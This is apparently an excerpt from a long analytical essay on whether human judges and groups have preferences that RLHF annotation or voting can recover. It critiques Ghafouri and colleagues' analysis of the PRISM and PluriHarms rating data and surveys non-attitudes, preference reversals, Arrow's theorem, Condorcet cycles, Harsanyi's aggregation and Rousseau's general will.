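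A shared bias that affects only some items can make the results look better. If every judge rates long texts 20 points too high, the difference between long and short texts adds to the variance between items, which researchers normally count as signal. The judges also agree more about which texts are worst, so a consensus analysis may give them higher competence scores. If the bias is equally strong in every group, it won't make any text function differently across groups.

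Romney and colleagues' method got only one question wrong in the general-knowledge test, because most students agreed with the false statement that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. The data as a whole still comfortably passed the check that the students were measuring the same thing, and the researchers found the mistake only because they already knew the answers.

A more serious example comes from the Guatemalan data, where 17 of the 24 informants classified polio as not contagious. The method assigned every disease to a category with more than 99.99 percent confidence, so it almost certainly classified polio as not contagious too. That result is correct for an anthropologist studying what people in the town believe, but wrong for someone who wants to know whether polio spreads from person to person.

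Finding a mistake that all the judges share takes evidence from outside the panel. Doctors can trace polio infections. A researcher who suspects that judges favour long answers can pad some answers with repetition and see whether their ratings rise. It is much less clear what outside evidence could show that everyone is wrong about how offensive a joke is.

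## Whether each judge has a settled preference to report

If a question asks which of two answers people prefer, a whole panel can't be wrong in the way the Guatemalan informants were wrong about polio, because the question is about the panel's own preferences. But some people may have no preference. Someone who has never considered which of two chatbot greetings is better will still click on one if the task requires it, and that click looks the same in the dataset as a firm opinion.

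### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse used the term *non-attitudes* for survey answers that don't reflect a settled opinion. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he analyzed surveys that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides between interviews, yet respondents' 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have produced more change. Converse concluded that a minority had stable opinions on this question and the rest answered more or less at random.

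The same instability could also reflect a weak preference rather than no preference. In a *random-utility model*, such as Thurstone's or the Bradley–Terry model, someone who picks A 75 percent of the time weakly prefers A.

Suppose half the public chooses A 75 percent of the time and the other half chooses B 75 percent of the time. Then 62.5 percent of people will give the same answer in two interviews (0.75² + 0.25²). We would get the same figure if a quarter of people had firm opinions, evenly divided between A and B, and everyone else tossed a coin (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5). A third interview wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because about 44 percent of people would give the same answer three times under either one. After a fourth interview, the figures would differ, with 34 percent giving the same answer every time if most people toss coins and 32 percent if everyone leans one way.

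Political scientists have argued about Converse's conclusion for this reason. Christopher Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed much of the instability in people's answers to vague questions rather than to a lack of opinions.

The average depends partly on how judges without firm opinions choose. Suppose a quarter of judges have firm opinions, and 80 percent of those prefer A. If the other judges toss coins, A gets 57.5 percent of the vote. A still wins, but the fitted gap in log-odds is 0.30 instead of the 1.39 that the judges with opinions would have produced, and recruiting more judges in the same proportions won't restore it. A can lose if the judges without opinions share a habit, such as clicking on the longer answer. If B is longer and they choose it 65 percent of the time, A gets 46 percent of the vote.

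### Preferences that depend on the question

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a different problem in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971). They showed students pairs of bets. In a typical pair, one bet had a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The other had a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later named the lowest price they would accept to sell each bet.

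Of the 173 students, 127 set a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was much rarer. Carelessness is a poor explanation because it would tend to produce reversals in both directions. Students apparently paid more attention to the size of the prize when setting prices than when choosing between bets.

Neither method obviously reveals the real preference. With a thousand more students, the choices would still favor the safer bet and the prices the riskier one. In *The construction of preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often have no complete ranking in mind and instead build a preference as they answer.

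A judge without a settled preference can still fit a model of random error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, recommend an account by the political scientist John Zaller, in which people hold many considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Suppose a judge has ten considerations about two answers, seven of which favor A, and decides by the first one that comes to mind. If each is equally likely to come up first, the judge picks A 70 percent of the time, just as someone with a weak preference would. Averaging over many occasions recovers that 70 percent, unless something about the task changes which considerations come up. For example, if the instructions mention safety, and safety favors B, every judge who reads them may shift towards B.

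### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues used these ideas to examine RLHF's assumptions that each annotator has a preference and that the task captures it. They divide annotators' answers into genuine preferences, constructed preferences, non-attitudes and *measurement artifacts*, which come from problems with the task, such as a misread scale. Their main test is consistency, since someone with a genuine preference should answer the same question in nearly the same way each time. They suggest excluding non-attitudes from training data or giving them less weight.

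Under the random-utility interpretation, this test is too strict for close comparisons. A judge who prefers A 75 percent of the time gives the same answer twice only 62.5 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent that Ghafouri and colleagues regard as a sign of non-attitudes. Excluding such judges would also remove the inconsistency that helps show how strongly people feel.

The repeated ratings came from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people held conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a scale like this adds some noise to each person's ratings.

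Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had responded to near-identical content, and in 136 of them (20 percent) the scores differed by at least 15 points. However, the models' replies were identical in only 65 of those 136 pairs, so the different scores in the other 71 may reflect differences between the replies. An appendix reports 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55 percent of which differed by at least 15 points. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The larger count may include different replies to a single prompt, which people rated side by side and had good reason to score differently.

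Requiring the same prompt, reply and model left 44 pairs, with an average difference of 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classified them as follows:

| Class | Pairs | Example of a reply | Its scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite response to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral response about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
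| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A repetition of the user's own message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a remark condemning people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

The researchers classified the pairs themselves and don't report how often independent coders would agree. They considered the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether reasonable criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange. They put all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings, in the non-attitude class, and none of the 18 pairs with subjective, value-laden or task-based content. They treat this strong association as evidence for their categories, but it results partly from their use of content type to assign the categories.

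The 57 percent also doesn't estimate how common non-attitudes are, because all 44 pairs were selected for inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this. The sample would exclude someone who has no opinion about greetings and always leaves the slider near 50, and could include someone whose real preference wavers.

Some of the 44 pairs may have another explanation. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two replies from the same model together. If the model happened to produce the same text twice, participants may have scored one copy lower because they thought they were meant to compare the two. Several of the examples are replies to mid-conversation remarks, such as thanks for some advice, that people are unlikely to have typed word for word on two occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the ratings as coming from different occasions, but any pairs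 rated on a single screen are evidence of a confusing task rather than of opinions that change over time. The dataset's records of each turn should show which pairs were rated together.

### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

Li and colleagues' judges rated each request in PluriHarms only once, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked at seven pairs of similar requests instead. One researcher judged three of the pairs equivalent and chose the more harmful request in each of the other four. On the equivalent pairs, a judge's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases (47 of 281).

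| Subject of the equivalent requests | Mean harm ratings | Differed by 15 points or less | Differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89% | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63% | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58% | 24% |

The judges who rated the app requests don't seem to have all wavered by a similar amount. Most were fairly steady, but a sizeable minority moved a long way. If the differences followed a normal distribution centred on zero, with 63 percent of them within 15 points, only about 7 percent would exceed 30 points, but 22 percent did.

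On the other four pairs, 7.9 percent of ratings put the supposedly milder request more than 15 points above the worse one. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these ratings as non-attitudes because, they argue, no coherent set of values would produce them. That interpretation seems too strong for at least one pair. Both requests ask about household objects that people use to injure themselves, but in one the writer adds that they want to avoid the risks. The researcher counted that request as less harmful, but a judge could reasonably worry about it more because it may come from someone in danger.

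Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 participants using two pairs of reworded requests. The mean rating moved by an average of 17.7 points per pair, but only two participants, about 13 percent, changed their ratings by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the sample is too small to add much.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the judges were paying attention, because Li and colleagues had already excluded people who failed attention checks, and the remaining judges rated clearly harmful and clearly benign requests sensibly. Yet one of these judges rated the two reactor requests 100 and 0.

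The checks are better at excluding people who are careless throughout than people whose attention lapses occasionally. Someone who clicked at random on 5 percent of the requests would still pass all three checks at least 86 percent of the time. The Goldman Sachs pair supports the reply better. Both requests are obviously harmless, so the 5 percent of judges who moved by more than 30 points probably had lapses of attention. Lapses should be about as common on the other two pairs, but more than four times as many judges moved that far on those, so inattention probably explains only a small part of the movement. The parallel reply for PRISM is weaker because it relies on the association between content type and classification.

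### Are consistent judges harsher?

Ghafouri and colleagues then gave each PluriHarms judge an inconsistency score that doesn't depend on repeated or reworded requests. They used three language models to sort the requests into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each theme, they divided the variance of a judge's ratings by the variance expected in a random sample of the same number of that judge's ratings.

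Judges with below-median inconsistency scores rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than judges with above-median scores, and inconsistency correlated with mean harm rating at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent judges are systematically more permissive, so inconsistency is not symmetric noise.

The score is a doubtful measure of inconsistency, though, because the requests within a theme differ. Li and colleagues deliberately included requests ranging from benign to clearly harmful. A judge who gives 5 to a question about preventing self-harm and 95 to a request that encourages it will have a high variance for that theme despite doing the task well. The scores also varied more between themes than between judges (variances of 0.036 and 0.008), as we would expect if they largely reflect the range of requests in each theme.

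The upper end of the scale could also produce the link with harshness, since people who rate near 100 have less room to vary. Dividing by the judge's overall variance removes the simplest version of this problem, because a judge who rates everything near 100 has a small variance both within themes and overall. The division doesn't help when ratings reach 100 on only some themes. Suppose two judges make no random errors and differ only in severity, with the severe judge adding 30 points to every rating, up to a maximum of 100.

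| Theme | Lenient judge's ratings | Lenient judge's score | Severe judge's ratings | Severe judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child harm | 60, 80, 100 | 0.33 | 90, 100, 100 | 0.05 |
| Self-harm | 60, 80, 100 | 0.33 | 90, 100, 100 | 0.05 |
| Privacy | 0, 20, 40 | 0.33 | 30, 50, 70 | 0.61 |
| Average | 60 | 0.33 | 81 | 0.24 |

The severe judge appears more consistent, although both judges have been perfectly consistent. In a dataset of mostly mild requests, the lenient judge would appear more consistent, because that judge's ratings would cluster at 0. A bounded scale can therefore create a link like the one Ghafouri and colleagues found. Testing whether it can create a link as strong as −0.65 would require a simulation with the real requests, and the paper doesn't report one.

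Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent judges changed the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6 percent of requests, but their appendix gives smaller figures. There, they repeatedly drew five judges and counted a request as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all the judges, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 of 150 labels, or 11.3 percent, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7 percent, so the published figure may combine the two comparisons. Even if every judge were consistent, separating severe judges from lenient ones would change some labels in a dataset chosen for its borderline requests.

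### Large errors and one-sided errors

Even very inconsistent judges don't undermine the argument for averaging if their upward and downward deviations cancel. The deviations nearly cancelled for the two requests about the app, where more than a fifth of judges moved by over 30 points but the mean moved by only 1.1. On the Goldman Sachs pair, the mean didn't move at all. These results show that error can be large, and they are what we would expect if it averages to zero.

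For the reactor requests, however, the mean fell by 14.9 points. With 91 judges, this shift is too large to be chance, and more judges would only measure it more precisely. If the two requests are equally harmful, at least one wording produced a one-sided error. This single pair is the paper's best evidence against zero-mean error in harm ratings, but one researcher judged the requests to be equivalent, and they may not be. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximize power output, which sounds slightly less like sabotage.

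The 44 PRISM pairs can't show whether the errors cancel, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them by the size of the difference, regardless of its direction. The 13.2-point gap between consistent and inconsistent judges would be evidence of one-sided error if the score measured carelessness, but it may only measure severity and the range of ratings.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's preference reversals contradict the assumption that errors average zero. If choices and prices both scattered evenly around the same set of values, they would not rank the bets in opposite orders. Converse's non-attitudes challenge a different assumption, that each judge has an opinion to report. If someone answers a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, the answers average one half and the deviations from it cancel, but that average isn't the person's opinion because the person has none.

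Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to the idea that richer noise models could handle these problems if they represent systematic effects such as wording. That seems feasible for constructed preferences if judges see several wordings. A model can also allow for people who guess, as Romney and colleagues' does, but it can't supply the opinions those people lack.

They also say the effect on trained models is an open question. They haven't tested whether filtering or reweighting judges improves a reward model, and they accept that RLHF works well in practice. The faults in the data may do little harm in ordinary use, or models may learn valid patterns despite them. The harm may also go unnoticed because people evaluate the finished models with judgments that have the same faults.

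A developer can measure how much each judge's ratings vary by repeating some items. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. To find one-sided errors, the developer would also need to reword some items and compare the mean ratings for the two versions, since counting the judges who changed their ratings doesn't show whether they changed them in the same direction.

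## Whether a group has a preference to be recovered

A person may have no preference until a question prompts one, but a group may have none even when every member's preference is firm and stable, because those preferences may not combine into a coherent group preference. In that case, even a survey that recorded each member's view perfectly would have no group preference to recover.

### Four things a collective value could be

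Suppose a town asks its residents to vote on the site of a new fire station. Someone who says that the vote found the right site, or the one the town wants, could mean any of four things:

- *An independent fact.* One site would save the most lives, whatever anyone thinks, and the votes are evidence of which it is.
- *A statistic of preferences.* Residents want different sites, and the town's preference is a summary of what they want, such as the most common first choice or the highest average benefit.
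- *The outcome of a fair procedure.* The residents need a decision they can all accept, and the winning site is right because a fair vote chose it.
- *Nothing prior to the rule.* The winning site is simply what this rule produced from these ballots.

More votes have a different effect in each case. If there is an independent fact, they can make the majority more reliable, under the conditions of the jury theorem. A larger sample also gives a better estimate of a statistic, whether or not that statistic measures anything else. If the aim is a fair procedure, leaving people out makes the vote unfair rather than inaccurate. On the last view, extra ballots only add to the rule's input.

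Majority rule has a good claim to be fair when there are only two options. Grossi presents Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, with an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only rule that always picks a single winner, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never turns a winner into a loser because it gained support. None of these conditions depends on there being a correct answer, so people can accept a majority decision as binding without believing that the vote identified one.

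The fire station vote also shows the difference between judging what is best for everyone and saying what you want for yourself. Suppose 60 of 100 residents live near site A and 40 live near site B. Site B would save more lives, and each resident who considers the question has a 70 percent chance of recognizing this. If they all vote for the site they want, the nearer one, A wins 60 to 40. If they all vote for the site they think is best for the town, B should win by about 70 to 30.

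Suppose half the residents of each neighbourhood vote for the site they want and half for the site they think best. B should get about 20 votes from the first group and 35 from the second. The total, 55, is neither the number who want B nor the number who would judge it best. If four fifths of the residents voted for what they want, A would win with about 54. A ballot that lists only the two sites leaves it unclear which question people should answer, and so does an instruction to choose the better of two chatbot answers.

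### Three voters in a circle

Sceptics about collective preference mostly attack the idea that it is a statistic of individual preferences. Their argument has four premises:

1. A group's preference would have to rank the options consistently, as a rational person's preference does.
2. The members' rankings are all we have to derive it from.
3. No acceptable rule turns every possible set of rankings into a consistent group ranking.
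4. Acceptable rules can give different results from the same rankings, and nothing in the rankings shows which result is the group's own.

Therefore, the sceptics say, a vote does not reveal a preference that the group already had.

Condorcet discovered that a majority's preferences can form a *cycle* even when each voter's ranking is consistent. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option wins, two voters would prefer the same other option.

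If the group votes on two options at a time, the order of voting decides the outcome. Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) illustrates this with three scouts deciding how to spend their treasury. If they vote on A against B and then on the winner against C, C wins. They might never notice that B would have beaten C. A member who wants C and controls the agenda could choose that order.

Fitting a reward model would hide the cycle in a different way. Each option wins three of its six individual comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three options the same score. The model then predicts an even split on every pair, although every pair splits two to one.

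### Arrow's theorem

One might hope that the fault lies with pairwise majority voting and that a better rule would avoid it. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that every rule has some fault of this general kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
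- *Social ordering.* The result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto.* If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no voter whose every preference automatically becomes the group's.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* How the group ranks two options depends on how people rank those two, and not on where they place any other option.

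With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting does not always give a ranking, as Condorcet's example shows. The Borda count always gives a ranking, but it violates independence, because moving C up or down on some ballots can change how the group ranks A and B.

The main step in a standard proof also uses Condorcet's cycle. A set of voters is *decisive* if the group ranks one option above another whenever all the voters in the set do.

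1. The set of all voters is decisive, by weak Pareto.
2. If a set can get one option ranked above another when everybody else wants the opposite, it is decisive on every pair. Suppose it can do this for A over C. Let its members rank the options A, C, B, and let everybody else put C above both A and B. The group ranks A above C by assumption and C above B by weak Pareto, so it must rank A above B. We said nothing about how the others rank A against B, so by independence the set always gets A over B. Similar arguments cover the other pairs.
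3. Now split a decisive set into two parts. One part ranks the options A, B, C, the other ranks them B, C, A, and everyone outside the set ranks them C, A, B. The whole set prefers B to C, so the group does too. If the group also ranks A above C, the part with the ranking A, B, C has got its way against everybody else. If it doesn't, then it must rank B above A, and the part with the ranking B, C, A has got its way against everybody else.
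4. Either way, a smaller set is decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single voter, who is a dictator.

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can meet his other conditions and be certain of avoiding a cycle. It doesn't show that any particular vote produces one. According to the Public Choice Society (2024), readers took Arrow to have proved the stronger claim that democracy, understood as majority voting, could not work.

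Independence is also harder to defend than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Arrow motivated it with the example of a candidate who dies after the poll, whose position on the ballots should presumably not matter. Mackie objects that the condition also rules out considering options that are plainly relevant. In the 2000 American presidential election, it would not allow the group's ranking of Gore and Bush to depend on what voters thought of Nader, even though he was on the ballot.

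### Should a group have a ranking at all?

Buchanan (1954), in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, questioned why anyone should expect a group to have consistent preferences. Cyclical preferences seem irrational in a person, but a group is not a person, and he accused Arrow of applying a standard for individual choice to collective choice. Buchanan's colleague DBx (2017), in *Quotation of the Day*, quotes his remark that voting and the market rest on a philosophy of individualism that "presumes no social utility".

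Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed the point in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their chapter "Individual Rationality in Social Choice" contrasts two approaches to collective action. One treats the group as the decision-maker and ranks its choices against a social goal. The other, which they adopt, treats individuals as the only real decision-makers and evaluates how well each achieves their own goals.

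Buchanan accepts the sceptics' conclusion but rejects their premise that a collective preference would have to be consistent, because he doesn't think groups have preferences at all. He therefore doesn't see cycles in majority voting as a failure. He even sees some good in them, since they prevent any one majority from ruling permanently.

Arrow replied in the second edition of his book that consistency is useful in practice. If the group's preferences are transitive (so that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C), its choice won't depend on the order in which it considers the options. This is a reason to want a group ranking, regardless of whose preference it represents, but it doesn't show that the ranking existed before the vote.

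Relaxing the requirement also gains very little. Suppose that only strict preferences must be transitive, so that the group can be indifferent between A and B and between B and C but still prefer A to C. That is enough to make choices independent of the order of voting. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, with Arrow's other conditions in place, there is then a set of voters, possibly a single dictator, that always gets its way when its members agree, and each member can veto any strict group preference opposed to their own.

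### One electorate and three winners

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker made the best-known case for doubting that a group has a preference to recover. According to the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, he used "populism" to mean the view that the will of the people ought to be government policy and that people are free when their wishes are law. He thought this view required a popular will that voting could discover. He argued against such a will partly because he thought cycles were almost universal, though usually hidden, and partly because different voting rules can produce different winners from the same preferences.

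An example from Mackie shows how the choice of rule can decide the winner:

| Voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

Plurality voting elects A, with 40 first places. A runoff between the top two, A and C, elects C by 60 to 40, because the supporters of B prefer C to A. The Borda count elects B, with 125 points to 95 for C and 80 for A. So every option wins under some familiar rule. The majority preferences don't form a cycle, since B beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote.

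Real ballots can also produce different winners under different voting methods. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014), in *Empirical social choice*, repeats Riker's example of scientists who ranked possible spacecraft trajectories. Two voting methods picked one set of trajectories, two others picked another, and plurality would have picked a third. Kurrild-Klitgaard also quotes Riker's summary, which is more cautious than the argument's reputation. Riker says that the outcome is sometimes as much a product of the method as of what people truly want, and that we usually can't know when.

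Riker goes further in other passages, quoted by Econlib, where he says that manipulated outcomes are meaningless because they are manipulated, and that unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless because we can't tell them from manipulated ones. He concludes that populism fails "merely because it is empty".

This conclusion doesn't follow. If a tenth of election results were manipulated and we couldn't tell which, we should be somewhat less confident in every result, but nine tenths of them would still reflect what voters wanted. The same is true of any dataset that contains a few unidentified mistakes.

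The argument from different rules is better, but it shows less than Riker claimed. A country's mean and median incomes usually differ, but both summarize the same real incomes. Similarly, the three rules summarize the same 100 rankings in different ways. Whichever rule we choose, 60 people still rank A last. The example gives us good reason to doubt that any one summary is *the* will of the people, but no good reason to doubt that there are facts about what they want.

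### When preferences fit on a line

The rankings in the table avoid a cycle for a reason that the economist Duncan Black identified in 1948. We can put the options on a line in the order A, B, C, with B as the compromise. Each voter has a favourite position on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line and the number of voters is odd, pairwise majority voting always gives a consistent ranking. The top option is the favourite of the median voter, whose favourite is in the middle when everyone's favourites are put in order along the line.

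This answers Arrow by showing that all his conditions except unrestricted domain can hold together. It also seems realistic for some questions, such as how much to spend on a road. People only have to agree that the options run from cheap to expensive, not on the right amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes makes people's preferences more orderly in this way.

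However, many options can't be ordered along a single line. Chatbot answers differ in length, caution and warmth, and someone may care about all three. In such cases Black's guarantee no longer applies, although cycles may still be rare.

Single-peaked preferences also don't settle the dispute between rules. The five ballots that elected A under Kemeny's rule and B under the Borda count were single-peaked. They gave a consistent majority ranking, but people could still reasonably deny that this ranking was the group's preference.

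### How often majorities cycle

Mackie's main reply to Riker is empirical. He examines every serious historical example of cycling, including Riker's claims about American politics before the Civil War, and argues that cycles and manipulation are not harmful, frequent or irremediable enough to matter.

Early theoretical work suggested that cycles should be common. If each of the six rankings of three options is equally likely, three voters produce a cycle about 6 percent of the time, and a very large electorate about 9 percent. As the number of options grows, the chance that one of them beats all the others falls towards zero.

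But the assumption that all rankings are equally likely greatly affects how often cycles occur. Suppose that in an electorate of a million, 17.5 percent of voters rank the options A, B, C, and each of the other five rankings has 16.5 percent. A then beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 50.5 to 49.5 percent, so there is no cycle. In a large electorate, even a slight shared tendency is enough to prevent a cycle. Kurrild-Klitgaard reports that when researchers allowed for similar preferences within groups of voters and for indifference between options, cycles could become rather rare.

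Real cycles are hard to confirm because elections seldom collect full rankings. One of Kurrild-Klitgaard's examples is the Romanian presidential election of 2009, in which Basescu beat Geoana in the runoff by 50.33 to 49.66 percent. According to Warren D. Smith's online analysis of polls, majorities preferred both Antonescu and Oprescu to Basescu, but preferred Geoana to either Antonescu or Oprescu. Smith put the probability of at least one cycle above 99 percent.

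That seems overconfident, because both cycles depend on Basescu's narrow win over Geoana. If about one voter in 300 had switched, Geoana would have beaten the other three and there would have been no cycle among the four. The other head-to-head results come from campaign polls, so biased samples or voters changing their minds between polls could also make a cycle appear where there was none.

*Public Choice Defended*, a hostile review, criticises Mackie for misrepresenting the sceptics' position rather than for his figures. It says that the charge of incoherence usually concerns instability among outcomes that could each win a majority, whereas a dictator would impose rules that no majority would support. If that is what the sceptics mean, majority voting still rules out the many outcomes that no majority would support, even when there is a cycle, and democracy is much better than arbitrary.

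Ingham (2013) describes Mackie's approach as a challenge to Riker's factual premise. That challenge leaves open what a successful vote measures. Even if cycles never happened and every group had a consistent majority ranking, we would still need a reason to treat that ranking, rather than, say, the ranking by average benefit, as the group's preference.

### Adding up how much people care

Another reply rejects the premise that people's rankings are all we have. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so he left the strength of people's preferences out of his rules. Mackie blames the whole impossibility result on this assumption, which he calls a dogma of economics.

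A rule that uses only people's preferences leaves out things that matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of moving some money from Peter, who is very rich, to Paul, who is desperately poor. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. If Paul were rich and Peter poor, Paul would still be in favour and Peter against, so the rule can't distinguish giving to the poor from taking from them.

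If we can compare gains and losses between people, we can add them up. John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for doing so in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that each person's preferences between gambles follow expected utility theory, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

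*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ (plus a constant).

The reasoning takes three steps:

1. If two gambles give each person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the list of individual utilities.
2. A coin toss between two prospects gives each person the average of that person's two utilities. It must also give the group the average of the group's two utilities, since the group follows expected utility theory as well.
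3. So averaging two lists of individual utilities always averages the corresponding group utilities. Only a weighted sum, with or without a constant, behaves this way.

If the group also prefers whatever every member prefers, none of the weights has to be negative. The result is remarkable because it doesn't assume that utilities should be added. But it does assume that the group has a very orderly preference, which Buchanan denied, so it doesn't show that a group has a preference.

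Some people who accept that groups have preferences would deny that those preferences are orderly. Suppose two patients each need the only dose of a medicine, and each has a utility of 1 with the dose and 0 without it. With equal weights, the group's utility is 1 whichever patient gets the dose, so it is also 1 if a coin toss decides. Yet many people would prefer the toss because it gives both patients a chance. The economist Peter Diamond made this objection in 1967.

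Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't provide the weights. In expected utility theory, we can multiply anyone's utilities by 10 without changing what they would choose, and we can cancel the change by dividing that person's weight by 10. Equal weights are therefore meaningful only if we already have a common scale for everyone's utilities. In the college example, information about a grant lowers utility by 1 unit for most students and raises it by 10 for a fifth of them, so equal weights give an average of +1.2. If each low-income student's weight were 0.3, the figure would be −0.2, and the theorem is consistent with either result. The theorem also uses one set of probabilities for everyone, so it doesn't apply directly when people disagree about what is likely to happen.

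For Harsanyi, the weighted sum represents an individual's *ethical* preferences, which are what that person prefers when they consider everyone's interests impartially. He distinguished these from the person's ordinary preferences. Each person has their own social welfare function and chooses its weights by imagining an equal chance of being anyone in the society.

On this reading the sum is a standard that individuals can apply, sometimes mistakenly, rather than a preference that belongs to the group. The college could therefore ask students which answer would do the most good for all students together, instead of which answer they prefer for themselves. A high-income student could then choose the answer with the grant information without wanting it. Students would have to compare one another's gains and losses, which they could not do from their own preferences alone. They might do it badly,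 but their answers would be judgments about what does the most good for all students.

### Votes as opinions about the common good

Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought citizens should vote this way. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he distinguished the *will of all*, which is the sum of private interests, from the *general will*, which aims at the common good. When an assembly considers a law, he wrote, it asks citizens whether the law conforms to the general will, not whether they like it. Someone who loses the vote should conclude that they were mistaken about the general will.

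Rousseau claimed that citizens who are outvoted were mistaken about the general will. Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld (1988), in *Rousseau's General Will*, explain this claim with Condorcet's jury theorem. If there is a common good, and each voter is more likely than not to recognize it, then a large majority is better evidence of it than any one voter's opinion. The claim would be absurd if it were about preferences, since people don't learn that they wanted something else by being outvoted.

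This also explains why Rousseau was hostile to factions. He complained that when citizens form blocs, there are only as many voters as blocs. Suppose 1,001 citizens are each right 60 percent of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is almost certain to be right. If they form 11 blocs of 91, each voting together and right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 75 percent of the time.

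Rousseau still overstated what losing a vote proves. If voters are independently right 60 percent of the time and the result is 501 to 500, the probability that the majority is right is only 60 percent. A voter with good information of their own could reasonably keep their opinion.

Joshua Cohen (1986) stated the general position in *An Epistemic Conception of Democracy*, partly in reply to Riker. On this view, a standard of correct decisions, such as justice or the common good, exists independently of how people vote. Votes express beliefs about what meets that standard, not personal preferences, and people adjust their beliefs in light of evidence, including what others believe.

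Riker's criticism doesn't directly apply to this position. If two rules give different answers, at most one is correct, and we can ask which rule is more reliable given the mistakes people make. Arrow's independence condition is also much less appealing here, because a voter's opinion of C can be evidence about A and B, as in some of the noise models for rankings.

The position rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that a standard exists apart from the votes, since otherwise voters have nothing to be right or wrong about. This is easier to accept for the fire station than for a choice between, say, more parks and lower taxes. The second is that voters are judging by that standard, because if they aren't, their votes are not evidence about it. When half the town voted for the nearer site, their ballots gave no information about which site would save more lives.

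We can ask some voters both what they want and what would be best for everyone, to check roughly whether they are answering the second question when they vote. If their two answers differ, the wording of the question matters. If their answers are always the same, they may be judging everyone's good by their own, or what they want may really be best for everyone.

### What a cycle shows

Suppose nine people rank three options. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B (six to three), B to C (seven to two) and C to A (five to four), so the majority preferences form a cycle.

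If the nine people are judging which option is best for everyone, at least one of these majorities must be wrong, because the correct order of the options can't go in a circle (though a few philosophers think it can). Under the Mallows model, with an accuracy of 0.7 for each pair, the probability that A is best is about 77 percent. The probability that C is better than A, as five of the nine believe, is only about 17 percent, because the judgments about B count against it. Choosing A therefore means concluding that those five people are probably wrong.

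If the nine people are reporting what they want, there can be a cycle without anyone having made a mistake. Five of them really do prefer C to A. The cycle is a fact about the group, and asking the same people again more carefully would not remove it. Choosing A may still be a sensible compromise, since it overrides the smallest of the three majorities, but the five who prefer C have no reason to change their minds about what they want.

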